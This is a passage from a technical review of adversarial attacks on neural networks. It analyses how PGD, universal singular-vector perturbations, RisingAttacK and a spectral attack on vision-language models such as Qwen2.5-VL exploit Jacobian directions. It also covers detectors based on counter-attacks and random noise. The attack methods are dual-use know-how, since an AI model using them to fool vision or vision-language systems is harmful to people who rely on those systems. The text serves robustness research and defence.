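This H equals JᵀFJ, where F is a matrix built from the class probabilities that maps any equal shift of all the logits to zero. For the three-pixel classifier, the top eigenvector of H is the margin's gradient, (1, −1, 4)/√18. The power method finds a useful direction here because logit changes that leave the probabilities unchanged do not affect the loss.

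The same distinction appears outside classification. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) studies networks that approximate the numerical solvers used for physical simulations. The input directions that such a network amplifies most were very close to those that the solver amplifies most. A perturbation along them moves the prediction and the right answer together, so it adds less to the error than one would expect from its singular value. An attack on the error also has to follow directions in which the network and the solver respond differently. The directions that change the error most were much further from the network's top directions than the solver's were.

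### Measured alignment on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues measured how closely real attacks follow the Jacobian's singular vectors. They attacked a seven-layer convolutional network with 93.5% test accuracy, using ten PGD steps and an l2 limit of 1.75, the smallest at which nearly every attack succeeded. To obtain the Jacobian at a given image, they held each ReLU on or off as it was for that image, ran many randomly perturbed copies of the image through the network, and fitted a linear map to the results. They used this method because computing the entries one at a time had proved numerically unstable. A standard decomposition of the Jacobian then gave all the singular values and vectors, which the power method would not have done. They compared the singular values at 200 random test images with those at the adversarial versions, and measured the alignment between attacks and singular vectors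 at a number of test images.

The main comparison uses the Jacobian of the penultimate layer, whose output is the feature vector that the last weight matrix maps to the logits. The adversarial perturbation had high cosine similarity with the Jacobian's top singular vectors, and the similarity fell steadily for lower-ranked ones. A random network did not show this pattern.

A second measurement used the logit Jacobian and 2,000 test images, and varied the size of the attack. Larger perturbations aligned less with the top singular vector of the Jacobian at the clean image. We would expect this if the Jacobian changes along the attack's path, because the clean image's singular vectors then describe only the start of the path. The largest singular value also tends to grow along the path in a normally trained network, as the next section discusses. Results were similar for l-infinity attacks.

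These experiments support the general idea that PGD finds the directions a network amplifies most more than they support Theorem 1, because they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The attacks used cross-entropy and finite steps, and at this distance the normally trained network was much less linear than the adversarially trained ones. The decline with rank also doesn't show that PGD was acting as a power method. A single gradient step already weights each singular vector by its singular value, so it should produce a similar but gentler decline.

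This affects the paper's explanation of why training on one-step attacks protects poorly against PGD. Roth and colleagues attribute the poor protection to a single round of the power method being too crude to find the top singular vector, which assumes that later rounds refine the direction. With cross-entropy and a constant Jacobian, later steps refine it only by shifting weight between classes. A good part of the gain from extra steps must then come from the network's nonlinearity, as the noise experiments on ResNet-50 in the previous section also suggested.

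*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) conjectures that iterative small-step attacks flip fewer ReLUs than one-step sign attacks and align better with high-energy columns of the Jacobian, which correspond to the pixels with the largest effect on the logits. Such alignment should raise a coherence score, so the score should be lower when more ReLUs flip. In a pilot on a VGG network, the correlation had the predicted sign for all three attacks tested. The pilot did not control for the exact size of the perturbation, and the paper leaves that test to future work.

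### Singular vectors that fool a network on many images

A more direct test is to compute singular vectors without using labels or losses, add them to images, and see whether the network's predicted labels change. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, did this with a single perturbation for all images.

They computed a hidden layer's Jacobian at 64 ImageNet images and stacked the 64 matrices into one. The top singular vector of this matrix is the perturbation that most changes the layer's output across all 64 images together. For the first pooling layer of VGG-19, a standard image network, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The power method finds the vector without storing the matrix, because automatic differentiation can compute the product of a Jacobian with a vector directly. They used a version of the method for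 l-infinity limits, scaled the result to change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and added it to 50,000 validation images.

The best perturbations changed the predicted label of 60% of the images for VGG-19, 52% for the smaller VGG-16, and 44% for ResNet-50. A perturbation computed from only 16 images changed VGG-19's prediction 56% of the time. An earlier method, which searches for the nearest decision boundary one image at a time, needed about 3,000 images to reach similar rates.

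The perturbations also worked on networks they were not computed for. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, in both cases more than the best perturbation computed for the target network itself. Many of the perturbations look like dense patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that different networks learn to detect edges in their early layers, so adding edge-like noise disturbs them all.

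This is good evidence that strongly amplified directions are harmful in themselves, and that images share them to a large degree. The size of the singular value is a poor guide to how harmful they are, though:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: images fooled | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
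| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

Within each network, the layer with the smallest singular value gave the most effective perturbation, partly because singular values from different layers are on different scales. If one layer doubles its outputs and the next halves them, the first layer's singular values double but the network's predictions stay the same. Khrulkov and Oseledets also report that networks with larger singular values tended to be easier to fool. That fits ResNet-50, whose values are mostly far smaller, but VGG-16 has larger values than VGG-19 in all four layers of the table, and VGG-19 has the higher best fooling rate.

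They point out that the fast gradient sign method is a special case of their attack. If the "layer" is the loss and there is only one image, the Jacobian has a single row, and the best perturbation under an l-infinity limit is the sign of that row. The power method then needs only one round. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the approach by truncating the perturbation in every round so that it changes only a limited number of pixels.

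### Perturbations built from singular vectors

Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right*, use the singular vectors for a harder task. Their attack, RisingAttacK, is designed to make the network's top K predictions match an ordered list of K chosen classes. For example, an attacker might want the network to rank "car" first, "tree" second and "table" third for a photograph of a cat.

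Each requirement is that one logit exceed another, so each corresponds to a difference between two rows of the Jacobian. Paniagua and colleagues stack these differences into a matrix they call the adversarial Jacobian, with about six rows per target class. They compute its singular vectors and, treating the network as linear, look for the smallest combination of them that meets all the requirements. Then they move the image, recompute the Jacobian, and repeat for 30 or 60 iterations.

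The title's claim that adversarial perturbations are combinations of right singular vectors is true of this attack at each iteration, but it follows from linear algebra and would hold for any network, even an untrained one. Any part of a perturbation outside the span of these vectors has no first-order effect on the requirements, so the smallest perturbation never includes it. The printed derivation also multiplies a list of inequalities by a rotation matrix, which does not generally preserve them. The reported success rates do not depend on that step, because they come from checking the real network's ranking.

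The method's weights can differ sharply from those of a gradient step. The smallest perturbation that changes the logits by c₁ along u₁ and c₂ along u₂ is (c₁/σ₁)v₁ + (c₂/σ₂)v₂. The singular values appear in the denominator because a weakly amplified direction needs a larger input change to produce the same logit change. With singular values of 10 and 5 and equal changes required, the perturbation contains v₁ and v₂ in the ratio 1 to 2, whereas the gradient step had 2 to 1. If an attack has only one requirement, such as raising dog above cat, its smallest perturbation is along the gradient of that logit difference and therefore favours the more amplified directions.

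Paniagua and colleagues compared RisingAttacK with QuadAttacK, their earlier method, on four ImageNet networks and 1,000 images, with five random target lists per image for each K. QuadAttacK first finds the changes it needs in the network's feature vector, then backpropagates them to the pixels. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and DEiT-B are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives success rates after 60 iterations, with RisingAttacK first and QuadAttacK second.

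| Network | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% | 83% / 83% | 66% / 21% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 83% | 41% / 0% |
| ViT-B | 94% / 100% | 57% / 100% | 99% / 78% | 95% / 33% |
| DEiT-B | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96% | 52% / 6% |

RisingAttacK is clearly better for long lists of targets. For short lists, the older QuadAttacK succeeds at least as often in nearly every case, and far more often on ViT-B with five targets, but RisingAttacK's perturbations are smaller. With one target on ResNet-50, RisingAttacK's successful perturbations have an average l2 length of 0.61, compared with 1.44 for QuadAttacK.

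The length also rises steeply with the number of targets. On ResNet-50, it goes from 0.61 for one target to 3.7 for twenty and 7.0 for thirty. We would expect this from the division by σ, because a single class change can rely on whichever direction the network amplifies most for that pair of classes, while ordering thirty logits requires control over many directions at once, including some that the network hardly amplifies.

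### Attacks that shift representations towards weak directions

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models through the Lens of Intermediate Spectral*, report what looks like the opposite. They studied Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, three vision-language models that take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. Each image patch and each piece of text has a representation, a long vector that the model's layers transform in turn. The researchers decomposed the weight matrices of individual layers and compared which singular vectors the representations align with before and after an attack.

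Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used an existing attack that pushes the representations at every block away from their clean values and does not use singular vectors. They ran it on 100 ImageNet images with an l-infinity limit of 0.005, then computed the share of each representation's squared length that lies along the ten most amplified and the ten least amplified directions of the next weight matrix. In the "gate" and "up" projection layers of the feed-forward blocks, the share along the least amplified directions increased, while the share along the most amplified ones stayed the same or fell. The attention layers showed no such trend.

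They then built an attack that rewards this shift, and compared the models' descriptions of clean and attacked images. On Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced a standard semantic similarity score by 8% to 20% more than the best existing attack, depending on the limit. The extra reduction was up to 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8% on Gemma 3. For Qwen2.5-VL, tuning had dropped the other part of the objective, so the attack only steered representations towards weakly amplified directions. Steering them towards the most amplified directions did only minor damage.

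Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how many of their weight matrices have a singular value close to zero. Gemma 3 fits this explanation because it has the fewest such matrices, with 12% below the 0.001 threshold. But LLaVA-1.5 has more than Qwen2.5-VL, 28% against 25%, and was affected less. Three models are also too few to establish the relationship.

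The shift seems real, and it is compatible with PGD following strongly amplified directions. One finding concerns the perturbation, which is the difference between the attacked and the clean input, while the other concerns the whole representation, which still contains most of what was there before the attack.

A representation can shift towards the least amplified direction even when the attack changes it only along the most amplified one. Suppose a layer amplifies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, and the clean representation is (3, 1) along these two directions. The weakly amplified direction has 10% of its squared length. If an attack changes the representation by (−2, 0), the result is (1, 1), and the weakly amplified direction's share rises to 50%. The layer's output falls from (30, 0.1) to (10, 0.1), so the attack has removed two thirds of the signal.

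The direction that a whole network amplifies most can also differ from the directions that its individual layers amplify most. PGD depends on the Jacobian from the pixels to the output, which is a product of many matrices. Suppose a first layer amplifies two directions by 100 and 1, and a second layer amplifies the same two by 1 and 10. Together they amplify them by 100 and 10. The best attack therefore uses the first direction, so an analysis of the second layer alone would find the perturbation aligned with the direction that layer amplifies least.

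Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) address the same issue in image classifiers in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They consider it unlikely that the most amplified directions of successive layers line up perfectly, so their bound on how much the whole network can amplify a perturbation includes a correction for the actual alignment. Their experiments also show that single layers can behave as the simple picture predicts. When a few large singular values dominate a network's weight matrices, attacks find the corresponding directions. In one example, a perturbation too small to change the label in an ordinary network grew enough inside a low-rank one to change it.

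To decide between the two accounts for vision-language models, one would need to subtract a layer's clean representation from its attacked one and compare the difference with the singular vectors of the map from that layer to the output. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not measure this. If the difference also lay along directions that the map amplifies weakly, the attack would be working by some route that the end-to-end Jacobian does not describe.

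## Whether an adversarial image is more sensitive than the clean one

A common argument says that an adversarial image should be more sensitive than the clean image it came from:

1. At the clean image, the network amplifies some directions much more than others.
2. The attack moves the image along those directions.
3. The adversarial image therefore responds especially strongly to further gradient steps.

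The fact that an attack follows the gradient does not by itself imply that the adversarial image is more sensitive than the clean one. The attack's direction depends on the Jacobian at the clean image and at the points along the way, while the response to a further step depends on the Jacobian at the adversarial image. That response may be larger or smaller than the response at the clean image.

A network that is exactly linear between the clean and adversarial images has the same Jacobian at both, so its logits are equally sensitive at both.

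A difference in sensitivity needs at least one of three causes:

- The Jacobian changes between the two images.
- The adversarial image has a smaller margin, so a smaller change in the logits flips its label.
- The logit gradient is different, which changes the length or direction of the loss gradient even if the Jacobian stays the same.

Each measure of sensitivity picks up some of these causes and misses others:

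| Measure | Changed Jacobian | Smaller margin | Different logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the logit Jacobian | Yes | No | No |
| Shortest perturbation that changes the label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length of the loss gradient | Yes | Only through the logit gradient | Yes |

### How the Jacobian changes along the path

Roth and colleagues measured how quickly the Jacobian changes around CIFAR-10 test images, using the seven-layer network from the previous section. They moved each image by increasing distances in random and adversarial directions. At each distance, they compared the network's actual feature vector with the one predicted from the Jacobian at the original image, and computed the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the new point.

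The normally trained network's Jacobian developed large singular values around the test images, and its features departed from the linear prediction much more than those of adversarially trained networks. After adversarial training, the largest singular value stayed low near the image, and the linear prediction remained good even in the adversarial direction, up to about the perturbation length used in training (1.75). The missing premise, that an adversarial image is more sensitive than the clean one, is therefore plausible for the normally trained network and mostly false for the adversarially trained one.

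These measurements are of the feature vector, so they don't show how much of the growth reaches the logits. The last weight matrix may remove changes along some of the directions in which the features became more sensitive.

There is no theorem that the Jacobian has to grow. When a ReLU switches, it adds a term to the Jacobian or removes one, and the effect depends on the weights and on which other units are on. But there are two reasons to expect it to grow on average.

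One reason an adversarial image may be more sensitive than the clean one is that attacks select for sensitivity. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.5, and moving in either of two directions from the clean image initially lowers the margin by 4 per unit of distance. After a distance of 0.05, some ReLUs switch, and the slope rises to 8 along the first direction and falls to 1 along the second. At a distance of 0.1, the margin has fallen by 0.6 along the first direction, which changes the label, but by only 0.25 along the second. Attacks that succeed within a tight distance limit therefore tend to be those that followed a path where the slope increased.

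The other reason is that even an ideal robust classifier would be sensitive at some images. Roth and colleagues describe such a classifier as nearly constant within each class, with sharp transitions between classes. An image that an attack has pushed to the edge of a class would sit in one of these transitions, where the classifier's Jacobian is large.

### Jacobian norms on clean and attacked digits

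*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) compared the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian on clean and attacked images. The network was a small convolutional one with 99.08% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attack was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest estimated decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

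They tested four versions of the network. Two had an extra phase of training with Jacobian regularization, a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training images. The last column gives the average length of DeepFool's perturbation as a share of the image's length.

| Training | Norm, clean images | Norm, attacked images | Increase | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.140 | 0.188 | 34% | 21% |
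| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1% | 22% |
| Jacobian regularization | 0.0315 | 0.0550 | 75% | 34% |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 | 81% | 36% |

The norm does not depend on the margin or on softmax, so the 34% increase is direct evidence that the normally trained network's Jacobian changes. The increase is much smaller than the differences in fragility that other studies report.

The relative increase is a poor guide to robustness. It is largest in the two networks that are hardest to fool, perhaps because the penalty flattens the network at the training images, so more of the change in the logits happens between classes. DeepFool also had to move the images further for these networks, so the Jacobian could change more along the way. Adversarial training almost eliminated the increase but only slightly lengthened the perturbation needed to fool the network.

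The absolute norms are hard to interpret. An MNIST digit has a length of about 9, so the perturbations for the normally trained network had a length of about 1.9. With gradients as small as those in the table, a perturbation of that length could overturn a margin of at most about 0.5, which is implausibly low for such an accurate network. The norms are probably on a different scale from the raw logits, in which case only the ratios are informative.

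Jakubovitz and Giryes say their theory predicts that the Jacobian norm is larger at adversarial images. Their argument uses the mean value theorem, which implies that if a perturbation changes the logits a lot for its length, the Jacobian must have a large norm somewhere on the straight line between the clean and adversarial images. But that point need not be the adversarial image. For example, the theorem holds for a linear network, where the norm is the same at every point on the line.

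### Attacks that stop at the boundary

An adversarial image can be much easier to flip than the clean one even if the Jacobian is the same at both. In the three-pixel classifier, the cat image has a margin of 0.5 and lies 0.118 from the decision boundary. If an attack moves the image 2% further than needed to reach the boundary, "dog" leads by only 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.0024 then restores the label "cat", about a fiftieth of the length the attacker needed.

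In a linear two-class network, let d be the clean image's distance to the boundary and L the length of an attack straight towards it. The adversarial image lies L − d beyond the boundary. It is easier to flip than the clean image if L is less than 2d, equally easy if L is 2d, and harder if L is greater. Which image is more sensitive therefore depends on when the attack stops. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, while PGD usually keeps raising the loss until its steps run out.

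Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with many classes. They studied the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the sum of two terms:

- the squared distance from the clean image;
- a large constant times the margin of the original label, or zero once that margin is negative.

Past the boundary, the second term is zero and the first pulls the image back towards the original. Therefore, if the attack succeeds, it converges to a point exactly on the boundary.

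Rottmann and colleagues then attacked the adversarial image a second time. If the first attack ended within ε of its limit point, the second stays within 3ε of that point. The proof assumes that the steps are small enough, that the constant is large enough, and that every linear region within 3ε of the limit point touches that point. As the first attack runs longer, ε and the perturbation that the second attack needs both shrink to zero. Clean images remain at a distance from the boundary, so in the limit the length of the second perturbation perfectly separates clean images from adversarial ones. The proof does not require the Jacobian to be larger at the adversarial image.

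The experiments came close to this limit. Rottmann and colleagues ran both attacks for 1,000 iterations and used the length of the second perturbation to tell attacked images from clean ones. With l2 attacks, a randomly chosen attacked image needed a shorter perturbation than a randomly chosen clean one 99.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% of the time on ImageNet. The second attack also restored the original label on 4,997 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 486 of 500 ImageNet images. The theory does not guarantee this when there are many classes.

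### The loss gradient can grow without the Jacobian

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and gives the correct label, cat, probability p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then 1 − p times the gradient of the difference between the dog and cat logits. The gradient of this difference comes from the Jacobian and is constant within a linear region. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 0.5 when p is 0.5. Within one linear region, the loss gradient is therefore 50 times larger at the decision boundary than at a clean image classified with probability 0.99, although the logits are equally sensitive at both.

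Past the boundary, the result depends on which label the loss uses. The correct label is still "cat", but the predicted label is now "dog":

| Image | Probability of "cat" | Factor, loss on the correct label | Factor, loss on the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| On the boundary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidently adversarial | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the loss is computed on the correct label, "cat", the confidently adversarial image looks 99 times as sensitive as the clean one. When it is computed on the predicted label, the two images are equally sensitive. The gradients of the two losses on the adversarial image point in opposite directions. A step that raises the loss on "cat" pushes the image further into "dog" and does not change the predicted label, while a step that raises the loss on "dog" moves it back towards "cat". A claim that adversarial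 images are sensitive to "further gradient steps" therefore has to specify which label the loss uses. A detector that examines incoming images has to use the predicted label because it does not know the correct one.

The clean and adversarial images can respond differently to gradient steps even when their Jacobians are identical. PGD rescales every step, so the length of the loss gradient does not affect how far it moves an image. With two classes and identical Jacobians, a rescaled step has the same effect on the logits at both images, apart from its sign. With more classes, the direction of the logit gradient can differ between the images by more than a sign. Suppose both images have the Jacobian from the previous section, with singular values of 10 and 5. If the logit gradient lies along u₂ at the clean image and along u₁ at the adversarial one, a gradient step of length 1 changes the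 logits by 5 at the clean image and by 10 at the adversarial one.

Softmax can also affect second derivatives. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are about ten times higher on average at adversarial inputs than at the originals. The Jacobian may change faster at adversarial inputs, but softmax alone could also explain the increase if the reported Hessian is that of the loss. In a linear region with two classes, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is about 25 times larger at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.99.

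### How much effort a second attack takes

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed detecting adversarial images by attacking every incoming image and counting how many steps the attack takes to succeed. They argue that training pushes clean images away from the decision boundary, while an attacker who wants an invisible perturbation stops soon after crossing it.

They tried several attacks for this purpose. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the l-infinity form of PGD started from the unperturbed image. Another attack uses only the predicted labels, not gradients. The table gives the average number of network queries each attack needed.

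| Data set | BIM, clean images | BIM, adversarial images | Label-only attack, clean images | Label-only attack, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 148 | 16 | 319 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65 | 14 | 744 | 252 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 1 | 451 | 143 |

Adversarial images took between a tenth and a third as many queries as clean images. The label-only attack never computes a gradient, so a different logit gradient cannot explain its results. The remaining explanations are a smaller margin and a changed Jacobian, and the number of queries is not enough to distinguish them.

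Zhao and colleagues also estimated the distance to the decision boundary for 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a method called CLEVER. It samples gradients around the image, estimates the steepest one, and divides the margin by it. These are the average scores for CIFAR-10:

| Images | Distance to any other label | Distance to the least likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 | 0.483 |
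| Fast gradient sign | 0.274 | 0.357 |
| BIM | 0.033 | 0.109 |
| JSMA | 0.013 | 0.092 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0005 | 0.104 |

An adversarial image's distance to any other label largely reflects when the attack stops. JSMA changes a few influential pixels at a time until the image gets the target label. The Carlini and Wagner attack converges to the boundary, and as expected, its images are 770 times closer to a boundary than clean images. The fast gradient sign method always takes its full step, here 0.05 per pixel value, and can land well past the boundary. Its images are only 1.4 times closer than clean ones.

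The distance to the least likely label is more informative about the Jacobian, because the attack does not try to reduce it. This distance is still 4.7 times smaller for images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack than for clean images. Part of the difference must come from a smaller margin, since lowering the winning logit brings every other label closer. Steeper gradients may account for the rest, but CLEVER measures only the ratio of the margin to the gradient norm.

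### What happens further past the boundary

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting, κ, which is the margin by which the new label must win. Zhao and colleagues raised it and attacked the resulting images again. On MNIST, the second attack needed an average of 1.01 iterations at κ = 0 and 42.6 at κ = 8. On CIFAR-10, it needed 1.37 iterations at κ = 0 and 24.5 at κ = 6. Confident adversarial images are therefore much harder to flip, as the margin explanation predicts. The first attack also had to make larger changes:

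| κ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation length, MNIST | 1.71 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| Perturbation length, CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

These lengths also give a rough estimate of how steep the margin is at the adversarial images. If the attack finds nearly the shortest perturbation each time, raising κ by 2 lengthens the perturbation by about 2 divided by the length of the margin's gradient. On MNIST, each increase in κ adds about 0.2 to the perturbation's length, so the gradient's length stays close to 10. On CIFAR-10, the added length grows from 0.11 to 0.17, so the gradient's length falls from about 18 to 12. Sensitivity along the attack's direction therefore does not keep growing beyond the boundary, and on CIFAR-10 it seems to decline. This is consistent with a classifier that is steepest in the transition between classes.

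However, the margin does not seem to explain all of the sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that flags an image if BIM flips it unusually quickly, and set the threshold so that about 10% of clean images are wrongly flagged. On MNIST, it caught every adversarial image up to κ = 15 and about 97% of them at κ = 20, where the perturbation was about twice as long as at κ = 0. In a linear two-class network, images perturbed that far would be about as hard to flip as the clean ones, so the detector would miss most of them.

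Something besides a small margin must be making these images easy to flip. Perhaps they have steeper gradients towards a third label, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure those gradients. BIM's l-infinity steps may also depend on something that the l2 length does not measure.

### Sensitivity to occlusion

In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slid a dark square across each CIFAR-10 image, instead of attacking it again, and computed the entropy of the class probabilities at every position. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. They averaged the entropy over all positions and called the result sliding mask confidence entropy.

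They compared 1,800 clean images with 200 adversarial images from each of nine attacks. Adversarial images generally had higher scores, but those from BIM, PGD and APGD (Croce and Hein's variant of PGD) scored close to clean images. The table shows how well the score separated the two groups for a 7×7 square and a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy. Each figure uses the best threshold for that attack, and guessing would give 50%.

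| Attack | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| JSMA | 96% |
| DeepFool | 90% |
| Fast gradient sign | 85.5% |
| PGD | 76% |
| APGD | 75% |
| BIM | 62.5% |

The score measures the average level of uncertainty, not how much the square changes the prediction, though Li and colleagues interpret a high score as unstable confidence. With two classes, an image on the decision boundary has an entropy of 1 bit, so it would score 1 even if covering parts of it had no effect. An image with a steady confidence of 99% would score 0.08, just under the paper's default threshold of 0.1. An attack that stops at the boundary can therefore produce a high score without making the image more sensitive to occlusion.

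A second result supports this reading. When the classifier was a ResNet-18 with only 80.8% accuracy, the best detection accuracy for any attack fell from 96% to 78%. Li and colleagues explain that a less accurate network is also less confident on clean images, so the scores of clean and adversarial images overlap more.

Occlusion is also a poor test of the Jacobian, which describes the response to small changes. A dark square is a large change, and it hides part of the adversarial perturbation along with the image. The occlusion scores are therefore mainly evidence about the margin. One could test for added sensitivity by comparing clean and adversarial images with the same initial confidence and measuring how much the square changes each prediction.

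The two studies seem to disagree about BIM. Zhao and colleagues estimated with CLEVER that BIM images were about 12 times closer to a boundary than clean images, while Li and colleagues could barely tell the two apart. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues used a version of BIM that stops as soon as the label changes, whereas BIM normally runs for a fixed number of steps and can carry the image well past the boundary.

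## How random noise affects clean and adversarial images differently

Some studies find that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than clean ones, and others find that it disturbs them less. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. After adding noise to an image, they can record:

- whether the predicted label changes;
- how far the logits move, or how far one logit moves relative to another;
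- how far an embedding moves, meaning the vector that a network computes for an image before comparing it with the classes.

Noise that moves an embedding only slightly can change the label, even when noise that moves another embedding much further does not. Suppose a network's embedding has two numbers, (a, b), and the margin (the cat logit minus the dog logit) equals a. If noise moves one cat image's embedding from (0.1, 5) to (−0.1, 5), the embedding moves by only 0.2, but the label becomes "dog". If noise moves another cat image's embedding from (5, 0.1) to (5, 3.1), the embedding moves 15 times as far, but the margin and the label stay the same.

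### Why noise can restore the original label

Many attacks stop soon after crossing the decision boundary, which leaves the wrong label with only a small lead. For example, if the top label leads by 0.5 at an adversarial image and by 5 at a clean one, noise that changes the margin by 1 can change the adversarial image's label but not the clean image's.

But a small margin cannot be the whole explanation. In a linear network, symmetric noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it. Because the wrong label starts ahead, noise of any strength restores the original label in fewer than half of the draws.

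In real networks, random noise can restore most of the accuracy lost to an attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan, in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, used PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack to find adversarial images as close as possible to the originals. The attacks cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 0%, and noise of a suitable strength raised it to about 85%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, noise raised accuracy from 0% to about 70%, compared with 76.1% on clean images.

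Moderate noise only slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. Uniform noise of up to ±0.03 per pixel value lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by one percentage point, to 92.6%, but noise of up to ±0.1 lowered it to 70.7%. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, Laplace noise, image compression and reduced colour depth all gave similar results when their changes to the image had the same l2 norm.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also classified many noisy copies of each attacked image and took the most common label. With 128 copies, accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was within three points of the clean accuracy. In a linear network with two classes, voting would recover the right label less often than a single noisy copy, because each copy is more likely to get the wrong label than the right one. The noise must therefore push these images towards the original label much more often than away from it.

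This can happen if the wrong label occupies a narrow region, as Rossolini's tests with biased noise also suggested. Suppose the wrong label leads by 0.5 at the adversarial image, and a step of length s in any direction perpendicular to the attack lowers that lead by 2s². Random noise in thousands of dimensions is almost entirely perpendicular to the attack, so noise of length 0.6 lowers the lead by about 0.72 on nearly every draw, which is enough to restore the original label.

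If the clean image's label leads by 5 and noise reduces that lead at the same rate, noise of length 0.6 leaves a lead of 4.28. The label doesn't change until the noise reaches a length of 1.58, so any length between 0.5 and 1.58 restores the adversarial image's correct label without changing the clean image's label. If the wrong label leads by 3 on the adversarial image, the range starts at 1.22, and if it leads by 5, no length works.

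Dziedzic and Krishnan added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to an adversarial version of an ImageNet photograph and collected 100 predictions at each level. The predictions went from the adversarial label to the original one, and then to unrelated labels. They called the range of noise levels that restored the original label the recovery window. The window shrank as the adversarial image moved further from the original, and eventually closed. They found a similar window for attacks on heart recordings, where perturbations with an l2 length between 0.7 and 1.6 restored the labels.

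### Loss gradients as the noise grows

Dziedzic and Krishnan also computed the loss gradient ten times for each of a set of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, treating a different class as the correct one each time. On 99% of the clean images, the shortest gradient was the one for the predicted class. After Carlini and Wagner's attack, this was true of only 1%.

For clean images, this mainly reflects the network's confidence, which shrinks the loss gradient for the predicted class.

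The result for adversarial images is more informative. This attack stops near the boundary, where the original and adversarial classes each have a probability of about 0.5. The loss gradient for either class is then about half the difference between their logit gradients. If all ten logit gradients were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the loss gradients for the other eight classes would be about 1.7 times longer than these two. Dziedzic and Krishnan instead found that the loss gradients for the original and adversarial classes were longer than the one for a random class.

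The adversarial image therefore lies on an unusually steep slope between those two classes. The slope may already have been steep at the clean image, since an untargeted attack tends to end in the wrong class that is easiest to reach.

Adding Gaussian noise to the adversarial images increased the gradient norm for the adversarial class and decreased it for the original class. The predictions returned to the original labels early in this process. With much stronger noise, the predictions became random and the two norms converged. On clean ImageNet images, the gradient norm for the correct class grew smoothly as the noise increased.

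The shift in probability from the wrong class back to the original one can explain the trends at the adversarial images, even if the Jacobian stays the same.

### Noise shifts the logits towards the original class

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured logits instead of labels. These are the same three researchers who linked PGD to the power method. Their test works as follows:

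1. Add many samples of random noise to the image and record the logits each time.
2. For each class other than the predicted one, calculate how much its logit rises on average relative to the predicted class's logit.
3. Subtract the average rise that clean images show for the same pair of classes, and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Flag the image as adversarial if the result exceeds a threshold for any class. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most is the best guess at the original label.

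In a linear network, the average rise in the second step would be zero for every image, because symmetric noise has no average effect. The test therefore detects the network's nonlinearity around an image, so its result cannot be predicted from the Jacobian at that image.

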